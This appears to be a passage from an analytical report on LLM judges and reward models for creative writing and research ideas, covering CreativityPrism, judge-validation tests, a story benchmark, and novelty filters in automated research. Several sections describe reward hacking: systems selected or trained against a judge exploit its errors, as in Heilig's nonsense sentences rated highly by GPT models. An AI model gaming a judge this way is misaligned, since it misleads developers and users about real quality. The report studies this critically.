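With Bornmann and colleagues' average reliability of 0.34 as *r*, the formula gives 61%, the same as the conference figure. With a perfect judge's correlation of 0.58 instead, it gives about 70%. On these assumptions, a judge scoring between 61% and 70% would be less noisy than another reviewer but would not fully match the standard that reviewers share.

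The biology model, at 69%, may still have substantial room to improve. One scientist's ratings of five distinct ideas may well be more consistent than scores from different reviewers, which would raise the ceiling. A better test would be to have a second expert, such as a co-author of the same preprint, rate the same five hypotheses, and then compare both the second expert and the reward model against the first scientist's ratings.

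### Other qualities, other fields and later standards

A model trained to judge one quality may be useless for judging another. In the study by Bao and colleagues, models trained only on novelty scored between 41% (in medicine) and 49% on feasibility across the four fields, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained only on probability did carry over to novelty in biology (62%) and medicine (61%), but scored just 52% in chemistry. Training one model on all three qualities avoided most of these losses.

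The preferences a model learns also depend on which question the experts were asked. Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis rose by 0.31 points for each extra point they gave it for probability, but by only 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. A judge trained to predict what scientists want to work on would therefore favour safe ideas. It might be useful to a funder with little money to risk, but it would be a poor measure of creativity.

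There is less evidence about transfer between fields. Bao and colleagues tested each specialised model only in its own field, so nobody knows how a biology model would perform in chemistry, let alone history. The leading general reward models, trained on other kinds of human preferences, did about as well as guessing when judging which hypothesis was more novel, scoring between 47% and 51%.

Sibley described a person without taste who studies what others admire, works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. He thought such a person could never be confident about a new case, because the next work might have all the usual features and still fail. A reward model is in much the same position when a work differs from those it learned from, and its score does not show that the work is an exception.

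Standards also change after a model is trained. Some tastes may change slowly. The reward model that Fein and colleagues built learned from stories posted before 2023 and still predicted 78% of votes on later ones. But it wasn't tested on stories from the earlier period, so we can't tell whether it had become less accurate. An idea can stop being novel much faster. Suppose a model trained in January gives a high novelty score to a proposed link between a gut bacterium and migraine. If another group publishes the same idea in March, the model will give it the same score in April unless it can look up new papers or has been retrained.

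Looking up new papers would correct a model's facts, but experts also revise their criteria. Schoenberg's early atonal music broke a rule that most listeners of the time took for granted, and a model trained on their judgments would have given it a low score. Later listeners who admired the music used standards that were absent from those earlier judgments. Bao and colleagues therefore expect their own models to need recalibration as fields develop, which means collecting new expert ratings.

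## What does a benchmark lose when it keeps only what a judge can score?

A benchmark builder who can't score a quality reliably can either keep the score and accept its errors, or drop it and leave that quality out of the benchmark. Hou and colleagues took the second option in CreativityPrism, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026. They wanted every score to be automatic, and they acknowledge that this forced them to leave out more complex qualities "such as genuine novelty".

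CreativityPrism combines eight existing tasks:

| Task | What the model does | What the benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Test | Lists unusual uses for 21 objects, such as a brick | Creativity of each use (LLM judge) |
| Divergent Association Task | Names ten unrelated nouns | Embedding distance between the nouns |
| Torrance questions | Answers 500 open questions, such as what would happen if people could no longer sleep | Number of relevant ideas, variety and detail (LLM judge) |
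| Torrance Test of Creative Writing | Writes 12 stories from plot summaries | Five yes-or-no tests (LLM judge) |
| Three-word stories | Writes ten stories of up to five sentences | Surprise and varied wording (formulas) |
| Creativity Index | Continues 300 openings of books, poems and speeches | Share of wording not found in a corpus |
| NeoCoder | Solves 198 programming problems | Working solutions, and techniques that no human solution used |
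| Creative Math | Solves 373 competition problems in a new way | Correctness, and difference from known solutions (LLM judge) |

The tasks produce 17 metrics, and a model's overall score is the average of its scores for quality, novelty and diversity. DeepSeek-V3 ranked first among 17 models, with a score of 0.695 out of 1. The models all date from April 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but anyone building a creativity benchmark today faces the same choices.

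### The two filters

Hou and colleagues first checked whether people agreed in their ratings. Ten PhD students and faculty members in computer science rated samples of the models' output, with three people rating each item. For the creative-writing tests, the researchers reused expert ratings collected by Chakrabarty and colleagues. They kept a metric that needed a subjective judgement only if the raters reached a kappa of at least 0.4, which by convention counts as moderate agreement. This is a demanding standard for judgements of quality, given that journal peer review has an average kappa of 0.17.

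The researchers then checked the LLM judge with a procedure from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. There is no answer key for a story, so the test compares the judge with the human raters one at a time:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge agrees with the remaining raters, and how closely the omitted rater agrees with them.
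3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge agrees at least as well as the omitted rater (ρ_judge), and the share on which the omitted rater agrees at least as well as the judge (ρ_human). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε lets a slightly worse judge pass because it is cheaper than a person.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

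Suppose three experts, A, B and C, decide whether each of 36 stories has an earned ending. Leave out A. The judge and A give the same answer on 27 stories, which are ties. On the other nine, B and C side with the judge five times and with A four times. Then:

ρ_judge = (27 + 5)/36 ≈ 0.89

ρ_human = (27 + 4)/36 ≈ 0.86

Hou and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for expert raters and 0.15 for researchers, following the test's recommendations. With ε = 0.2, the judge has to be significantly above 0.86 − 0.20 = 0.66. A t-test on the 36 differences gives p ≈ 0.005, so the judge wins against A. If it also wins against B or C, it passes.

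The test's result depends on the number of items. If B and C had sided with the judge on three of the nine stories and with A on six, the p-value would have been about 0.09 and the judge would have lost to A. Four times as many stories in the same proportions would have reversed that result. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, but CreativityPrism had only 36 stories, 42 answers to Torrance questions and 48 new maths solutions. The main error with samples this small is that adequate judges fail the test. In an extreme case, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters judged only ten pairs each, too few per rater for the test's main result to be informative.

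### What the benchmark left out

The two filters account for some of the omissions from CreativityPrism. Others came from the raters' comments or from the lack of any automatic scoring method:

| Left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| Originality of answers to Torrance questions | Kappa below 0.4 |
| Two of the seven types of Torrance question, "story writing" and "just suppose" | Raters found the answers too subjective to judge |
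| Nine of the 14 creative-writing tests | Experts agreed too little, or the LLM judge failed |
| The Creativity Index's search for passages with a similar meaning | High computing cost, and results that depended heavily on a chosen threshold |
| 27 maths problems that ask for a proof | To make LLM judging more reliable |
| Scientific discovery and inventive design | No automatic evaluation available |
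| "Genuine novelty" | Hard to assess even for people |

Some of these omissions are easy to defend. If three people can't agree on how original an answer is, the researchers have no clear standard for testing a judge. But one of the omitted creative-writing tests is whether a story has meaning below its surface, and the experts' kappa for it was 0.66, as high as for any test that stayed. Under the rules that Hou and colleagues describe, that leaves only the LLM judge's failure as a reason to drop it.

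This was a serious loss, because the test had separated *New Yorker* stories from GPT-4's more sharply than the tests for clichés, earned endings and original themes, all of which stayed in the benchmark. Experts could recognise this difference between very good and mediocre fiction, but the benchmark can't test for it until a machine can recognise it too.

Three of the five remaining creative-writing tests still concern originality (original themes, original form and avoiding clichés), and the experts reached a kappa of at least 0.4 on each. The researchers who rated the Torrance answers had trained on at most three examples. Their kappa just passed 0.4 for the number, variety and detail of ideas, but not for originality. Hou and colleagues conclude that originality in this task is not well defined even for people.

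Another explanation is that judging originality takes expertise, which would fit the evidence that experts and novices judge creative work differently. But the two groups also did different tasks. The experts answered yes-or-no questions about stories ranging from GPT-3.5's to *The New Yorker*'s, and kappa tends to be higher when works differ so much in quality. The researchers scored only language models' answers, from 1 to 5.

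Other results from the same benchmark suggest that expertise is not the whole explanation. Researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.65 when rating the creativity of a single use for an object, and 0.45 when deciding whether a maths solution was new, with the known solutions in front of them. A Torrance answer may contain a dozen ideas, some more original than others, and the rater has no stated reference set to compare them with. Researchers could test whether expertise makes the difference by asking people with long experience of judging ideas to rate the same 42 answers on the same scale.

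### Coverage against accuracy

The psychologist Samuel Messick named the two ways a test can mismeasure its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of that quality, as a driving test would if it covered only parking. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the quality, as they would if the examiner gave instructions in a language that some candidates barely understood.

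AI benchmarks have both problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks set out to measure, their tasks and their scoring.

CreativityPrism under-represents creativity because it leaves out originality. When Hou and colleagues first tried LLM judges on the Torrance answers, the judges gave higher scores to long-winded answers, including ones padded with greetings and closing remarks, which is a clear case of construct-irrelevant variance. The judges also failed to mark down answers that repeated one idea in different words. The researchers now have the judge condense each answer before scoring it. It is harder to remove the advantage that recently trained models have when a metric compares their writing with older writing.

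Filtering out unreliable metrics reduces irrelevant variance but increases under-representation. A simple model shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose creativity is the sum of two equally important and unrelated parts, craft and originality, each with a variance of 1. The benchmark measures them with random error, and their reliabilities are r_c and r_o. The correlation between the benchmark's score and true creativity is then:

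craft only: √( r_c / 2 )

craft and originality: √( 2 / (1/r_c + 1/r_o) )

If craft has a reliability of 0.9, scoring it alone gives a correlation of 0.67. Adding an originality score changes the result as follows:

| Reliability of the originality score | Correlation with true creativity |
|---|---|
| No originality score | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 |

In this model, dropping originality helps only if its reliability is less than a third of the reliability of craft. A cut-off of 0.4 would therefore remove some scores that make the benchmark more accurate. CreativityPrism applies its cut-off to kappa among raters, which differs from the reliability of a model's final score. The final score averages hundreds of Torrance answers, so random errors partly cancel out, which strengthens the case for keeping a noisy metric.

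The best argument for keeping only what a judge can score is that the judge's errors may not be random. If a judge prefers machine prose or long answers, scoring more answers won't average out that preference. The preference is also harder to detect when human raters disagree.

Leaving out a metric can even reverse a ranking. Here are invented scores for two models:

| | Craft | Variety | Originality | Average of all three | Average without originality |
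|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Model B is ahead by 0.10 when originality counts and behind by 0.10 when it doesn't. Dropping a metric is less likely to reverse a ranking when that metric correlates closely with the remaining ones, because they can substitute for it. In CreativityPrism, novelty metrics correlate least with those of the other dimensions, so the other scores are a poor substitute for them.

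Hou and colleagues compared four ways of combining their 17 metrics and found that the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 or more. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on how the metrics are combined. But all four methods used the same 17 metrics, so the comparison can't show how the omitted ones would have affected the ranking.

One of the main findings may depend on the omissions. The largest models' average lead over smaller open ones was 0.24 in maths and coding and 0.18 in creative writing, but only 0.07 in divergent thinking, which includes the Torrance questions. Hou and colleagues call this last lead not significant in the abstract, although a test in their appendix found it statistically significant. They suggest that developers do little to train models for divergent thinking. They may be right, but divergent thinking is also the domain that lost its originality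 metric and two types of question, and the lead might have been larger or smaller with them included.

### What a passing judge proves

All the LLM judges for subjective metrics in CreativityPrism passed the Alternative Annotator Test, but so could a useless judge. Suppose three experts decide whether each of 36 stories is original, and the judge says "no" to every story:

| Number of stories | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Judge |
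|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |

The experts' kappa is exactly 0.40, so the metric passes the first filter. With expert A left out, the judge does worse than A on the three stories that B and C both called original, and better on the three that only A called original. The other 30 are ties. Both ρ_judge and ρ_human are 33/36, or 0.92, and with ε = 0.2 the p-value is about 0.003. The same calculation applies to B and C, so the judge beats all three experts even though it identifies no original stories and its kappa with each expert is zero.

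These numbers are invented, but the sample size and the allowance match those CreativityPrism used for stories. The real data were probably lopsided too, because the 36 stories came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which had failed most of the creative-writing tests. The judge's prompt even contained the words "most answers should be negative". The real judge didn't always answer no, since it passed the endings of all 12 stories by DeepSeek-V3, but a pass alone is weak evidence that a judge can recognise the rare good story. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant of their test for use with lopsided answers, whereas Hou and colleagues measured agreement on the creative-writing tests with plain accuracy.

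A newer test by some of the same researchers would catch the judge that always says no. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw panels of human ratings, replace one rating per item with the judge's, and measure how much agreement falls. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. For panels of three, the largest fall they allow is:

allowed fall = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the human raters)

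In the example, alpha among the experts is about 0.41, so the allowed fall is 0.06. Replacing one expert's answer with "no" lowers alpha to about 0.16, so the judge clearly fails. Unlike the original test, the new one also works when different people rate different items.

Omar and colleagues stress that a pass shows only that a judge can replace a rater, not that the ratings contain useful information. They therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. CreativityPrism's cut-off is twice as high, but it uses a different agreement statistic. With a cut-off as low as 0.2, some of the omitted metrics might qualify for testing.

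A pass can also mean less when researchers try several judges, because each extra judge adds another chance of passing by luck. Hou and colleagues started with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. If it failed, they tried GPT-4.1, then the average of the two, and finally the judge from the paper that had introduced the task. The creative-writing tests passed with the first choice, but the maths novelty metric ended up with the last. If each of four unsuitable judges independently had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time.

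Omar and colleagues found that judges passed in 35.3% of cases with one standard prompt, but in 47.3% with the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge. Some of that increase probably reflects better prompts, and some may be luck.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B were also among the 17 models ranked, so each scored some of its own work. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of judge may introduce a bias they haven't fully measured, and suggest using a panel of judges in future.

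### Weaknesses in the remaining novelty scores

Some of the weak correlations among CreativityPrism's novelty metrics are negative. Across the 17 models, the surprise score for short stories and the new-technique score for programs had a correlation of −0.25. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to weakly positive.

Hou and colleagues reply that novelty is always relative to something, and that the point of comparison differs by task. The coding metric compares a program with human solutions, whereas the surprise metric measures changes of meaning between neighbouring sentences. They consider the low correlations a strength, as evidence that no single metric represents novelty well. This is a good reason to report several novelty scores, but also a reason not to average them. A model with a novelty score of 0.5 might be moderately inventive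 everywhere, or very inventive in mathematics and conventional in fiction. Hou and colleagues advise readers to choose the dimension and domain closest to their interests, and say that the overall score is only for convenience.

The coding metric has a more basic flaw, which Hou and colleagues also point out. It counts programming techniques that don't appear in human solutions, whether or not the program works. Nonsense would therefore get a perfect score. The benchmark's hardest version, which forbids five common techniques per problem, comes close to demonstrating this:

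| Model | Programs that worked and obeyed the rules | Score for new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 73% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0% | 44% |

Mistral-7B, one of the smallest models in the study, beat two of the strongest without solving a single programming problem. CreativityPrism's total score uses the version of the task with no forbidden techniques, which CreativityPrism describes as the version where the confusion between failure and novelty is most visible. The benchmark scores whether programs work separately, under quality, but then averages quality with novelty, so a failed program can still earn points for being unusual. The maths task avoids this by counting a solution as new only if it is also correct.

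A model's score for thinking of unusual uses for objects depends heavily on how researchers ask. They first asked for creative uses, then sent follow-up messages such as "Is this the best you can do?" and counted the best results. Mistral-7B scored 0.39 on the first request and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.21. After the follow-ups, Mistral-7B scored 0.57 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.70. Responding well to criticism may be part of creativity, but a user who asks only once would see Mistral-7B rank higher.

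Finally, each model wrote only 12 stories for the creative-writing tests. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, the standard error of its pass rate is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / 12 )

This reaches 0.14 when *p* is 0.5, so gaps of one or two stories mean very little. On original themes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed with four stories, OLMo2-13B with three, GPT-4.1 with two and DeepSeek-V3 with one. These results don't show that OLMo2-13B has more original themes than DeepSeek-V3.

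Hou and colleagues repeated the creative-writing task five times with 14 of the models and report that the scores were stable. The repeat runs measure how much a model's scores vary on the same 12 plots, but a general claim about its creative writing requires evidence of how it would do on different plots, which these runs can't provide.

### A story benchmark that keeps every question

Lechmazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, by contrast, keeps questions about originality and other literary qualities without first checking whether the judges agree with people. Each model writes about 400 stories of 600 to 800 words. Each story must include up to ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. For one prompt, the elements included a natural history illustrator, an infinity symbol pendant and a rooftop canal system.

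Seven LLMs grade each story from 0 to 10 on 18 questions. Eight concern craft, including plot, originality and prose, and together make up 60% of the score. Ten concern the required elements and make up the other 40%. The formula penalises uneven stories:

story score = ( Σ weight × √grade )²

With two equally weighted grades of 9 and 4, the score is (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2)² = 6.25, slightly below their ordinary average of 6.5.

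GPT-5.2 came first with 8.51, and 13 of the 23 models scored between 8.07 and 8.51. These averages are precise, with a standard error of about 0.015 for GPT-5.2. The leading group stayed much the same when lechmazur removed any one of the seven graders, so the result doesn't depend on one grader's preference for its own work. Neither check can detect a preference that all seven graders share.

lechmazur acknowledges that nobody can be certain the grades are correct without human validation, but argues that their consistency suggests they measure something real. One piece of evidence is that the craft grades and the element grades correlate at 0.84. The correlation could also mean that the graders form one overall impression of a story and let it influence every answer, as the LLM judges in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues seem to have done. If so, the originality question adds little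 real coverage, even though it appears in the rubric.

The score therefore measures how well a model fits required elements into a story that other LLMs consider well made. A grader can check fairly easily whether a story uses a pendant, but it is harder to judge whether the pendant adds meaning to the story. As models improve, they are likely to include all the elements reliably, and that part of the score will become saturated, meaning that the leading models will score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them.

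Individual questions can reach that point early. In CreativityPrism, DeepSeek-V3 scored 12 out of 12 for earned endings, while experts gave *New Yorker* stories 91.7%. The model may write endings that good, or its judge may have been more lenient than the experts. Either way, a model that writes better endings can't get a higher score. A perfect score on required elements also doesn't mean that a story is original or that people would want to read it.

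Grading stories one at a time also misses repetition between them. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticises existing benchmarks for not penalising mode collapse, a model's tendency to keep producing similar work. A model could give all 400 stories the same kind of ending without losing marks, as long as each ending worked by itself. CreativityPrism has a diversity dimension, but most of it measures variety within one answer, such as a list of ten nouns, rather than across a model's stories.

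Epoch AI labels the first version of the story benchmark "Flawed" on its page *Lech Mazur Writing* and no longer updates the results there. The developer has since replaced the 0–10 grades with pairwise comparisons, which can separate two models even when both would get nearly full marks. But as Epoch AI points out, the new ratings depend on which models are compared. A model's rating can change when another model is added, even if its own stories stay the same, so the ratings can't show whether machine fiction as a whole is improving. The evaluators are still language models, so any literary quality they fail to recognise still goes unscored.

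## What happens when systems are trained or selected to please a creativity judge?

A benchmark uses a judge's scores to compare systems. Developers can also use the scores to improve a system, either by generating many stories and keeping the one that scores highest, or by training the system to write stories that score higher. A judge that is good enough to compare systems can fail at both, because favoring high scores also favors the stories the judge overrates most.

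### Selecting the judge's errors

Suppose a model writes many stories and a judge scores them. Put true quality and the judge's scores on scales where the average is 0 and one standard deviation is 1, and let the two correlate at 0.3. This is a realistic figure, since Bao and colleagues found no untrained judge whose ratings correlated with scientists' above 0.35. The score then consists of a little quality and a lot of error:

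judge's score = 0.3 × quality + 0.95 × error

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, and quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning story's true quality averages only 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. Quality contributes 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.23 to the winning score, and error contributes the other 2.28. About one winner in five is worse than the average story. A perfect judge would do better with only three stories, since the best of three averages 0.85.

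Quality does at least keep rising in this model, because it assumes that the judge's errors are well behaved even at the extremes. Now suppose that one story in 200 is nonsense of a kind the judge always ranks first, and that its true quality is −2. The chance that nonsense wins grows with the number of stories:

| Stories to choose from | Winner's score, no nonsense | Winner's quality, no nonsense | Winner's quality, with nonsense |
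|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | −1.98 |

Choosing from 10 stories still helps, but choosing from 100 is worse than picking a story at random. An ordinary check of the judge would probably miss the problem, because a sample of 36 stories, the number CreativityPrism used, would contain no nonsense 83% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse. The model writes several stories for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Unlike picking the best of many stories, this changes what the model writes. After enough rounds, a habit that raises scores may go from appearing in one story in 200 to appearing in most.

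### Heilig's nonsense sentences

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's models reward nonsense when they judge writing. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words related to the body, film noir or technology. He repeatedly asked the models to rate the versions' literary quality out of 10.

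According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, and they consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated passage included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument also changed its rating, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

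GPT-5 sometimes writes incoherent literary prose. One explanation is that OpenAI trained it to write text that other language models score highly. Heilig's tests fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they show only what the judges reward, not how OpenAI trained the model.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had started calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected somebody at OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. If so, the fix was narrow, since he still found the effect in later models.

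Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that people may not be very different. Human readers can reward qualities that a critic would not. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* paired ten winning entries from a flash-fiction competition with stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know the stories' origins found the machine versions kitschy even when they liked them better. A model trained to please those readers might therefore produce more kitsch, even if the judge predicted their enjoyment perfectly.

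### Training writers against a judge

Researchers who train writing models this way have tried to make the judge harder to exploit. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained a small model with an LLM judge that scored each text 1 or 0, and refined the judge's prompt through adversarial training, in which a generator tries to fool a detector. The paper reports "excellence rates" of 92.4%, 96.6% and 95.0% on three evaluation metrics, generally higher than the rates from training against a reward model.

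A pass-or-fail score gives the writing model no reason to push a trick to extremes, since all passing stories get the same score, even nonsense. But the model also gets no extra reward for writing a brilliant story instead of a competent one, and once nearly every story passes, it can learn little more from the scores.

*RLMR* (2025) splits the judging between two models. A reward model scores qualities such as literariness and emotional expression, while another model checks whether the text follows instructions about length, format and style. Training adjusts the weight of each score according to how well a group of sampled texts follows the instructions. This should stop the model being trained from earning a high score with beautiful prose that ignores the request, but the judgement of literariness still depends on the reward model.

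The reward model for storytelling in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also explains its preferences in words. Developers can read the explanations and may notice a bad one. However, Fein and colleagues found that writing out reasons made their trained judges less accurate.

Higher scores from the judge used in training are weak evidence that the writer has improved, because they should also rise if the writer has learned to exploit the judge. Readers who had no part in the training are a better test. Fein and colleagues used such readers to check selection rather than training, and found only a modest preference for the stories their reward model ranked highest.

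### Novelty filters in automated research

Systems that automate research can generate far more ideas than anyone can test, so many filter their ideas for novelty. The first version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist searches a database of papers and labels an idea novel if it finds no clear match. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports a test in which the system generated ten ideas and labelled all of them novel, along with the two ideas it had been given as starting points. Several of these ideas were well known, including micro-batching, an established way of training a model on small batches of data. The paper suggests that the system was matching keywords rather than comparing ideas in depth.

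A filter can also be too strict. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing novelty checks and their own, ClaimNov. They rewrote 95 recent machine-learning papers as 380 proposals that looked new, then gave each check a proposal and a set of up to 20 papers that included the original. A good check should reject the disguised copy when the original is in the set and accept it when the original is removed.

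They also tested 400 machine-generated ideas that contained at least one contribution found in later papers and none found in the earlier papers supplied. Rejecting one of these means throwing away something that researchers went on to do. The table shows results for six of the checks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| Novelty check | Copies rejected, original in the set | Copies rejected, original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
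|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Check by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The AI Scientist's novelty check accepted every idea in the 2025 evaluation but rejected half of the later-realised ideas in Liu and colleagues' test, which used a newer judge and replaced the keyword search with a better search over a small set of papers. The original system may therefore have accepted old ideas because its search missed the relevant papers, whereas a judge given closely related papers can too readily classify an idea as old.

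ClaimNov breaks a proposal into separate claims and rates how fully earlier papers cover each one. This helps with proposals that add new work to something established, as most research does. When Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov accepted 91 of the ideas, CoI-Agent 76 and the first AI Scientist 18.

ClaimNov's designers also designed the test, and its lead over CoI-Agent on whole proposals could be due to chance. The labels for later-realised ideas came from another language model, so the exact rejection rates are uncertain. But the gap between 1.5% and 96% is far too large for labelling errors to explain.

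Liu and colleagues class Google's AI co-scientist with systems that treat novelty as advice or a score rather than a strict pass or fail. They did not test the co-scientist's judgements. In such a system, a mistaken judgement may lower an idea's rank without removing it.

### What happened to the selected ideas

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 machine-written research documents instead of rating how novel they seemed. The experts found that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it without acknowledging it. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching this copying.

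The most demanding follow-up had researchers carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 experts an idea from either a person or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their average scores out of 10 with those that experts had given the ideas on paper:

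| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The final differences between the groups were not significant when the analysis counted each idea once, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse. It does show that human experts, not just LLM judges, had overrated the AI ideas on paper.

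LLM judges are likely to add to this problem, because they tend to favour machine-generated ideas. Bao and colleagues had two judges rate the novelty of scientists' hypotheses and AI-generated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36, while DeepSeek-R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20.

In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, judges scored how well research questions addressed a gap in earlier work. GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3, against 1.98 for the questions that the papers' authors had pursued. Experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the structure of a research gap but weren't very original. A system trained on such scores could raise them by learning to phrase its questions as research gaps.

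*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a judge's scores with what researchers later published. A language model with access to papers from before June 2023 proposed 100 ideas. Jiang matched them with papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its most influential match. The judge's novelty ratings correlated negatively with this score (−0.29). Jiang warns that training systems to please such judges could produce "impressive-sounding but ultimately vacuous ideas".

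The warning is reasonable, but the negative correlation is weak evidence for it. An idea that nobody else had would match no later paper, so a judge that scored originality accurately might also produce a negative correlation. The language model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have memorised some of the "future" papers it seemed to predict.

Some evidence also supports LLM judges. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts on ten pairs of reports from automated research with the verdicts of five people with graduate training per pair. The judge agreed with the majority on eight pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but needs a larger test.

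### Loss of variety

Selection can also make a system's output more uniform, even if every selected work is good. Suppose a model writes four kinds of ending equally often and readers like them equally, but the judge always gives twist endings a tenth of a point more and nothing else about the stories affects the score. The highest-scoring of 20 stories will then have a twist unless none of the 20 does. The chance of that is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so twist endings go from 25% of the output to 99.7%, a change that can't be detected by scoring stories one at a time.

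In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers already are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the answers from one model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

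When an earlier study asked models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes this description. In its sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest were scattered among many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics it tested.

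Their more important objection is to the 0.8 threshold. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% still exceeded it because they shared a subject and format. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more uniform the models are than people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

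Jiang and colleagues then tested how judges handle different answers of similar quality. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. The correlations were lower among answers that people had rated about equally good, and also among the answers people disagreed about most.

Part of the first drop is automatic, because a judge's scores correlate less with quality when quality hardly varies. But a judge may still give equally good answers different scores, as in the example of the endings, and this is a danger for training. The study doesn't establish that judges caused the uniformity it measured, which could also come from shared training data or from models learning from one another's output.

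### Choosing directions for AI safety research

Mistakes in choosing research ideas could be especially harmful in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. AI companies expect to hand much of their safety research to AI, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls automating this work "really important" and thinks it has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways.

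Selecting research proposals by a judge's scores can favor the wrong ones. In Jiang's study, a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for alignment scored 8.0 out of 10 but was too broad to match any later paper. An automated laboratory that generated thousands of proposals and funded the highest-scoring ones could spend most of its budget on ideas like this. If it used a filter like the AI Scientist's, it might also discard many ideas worth pursuing.

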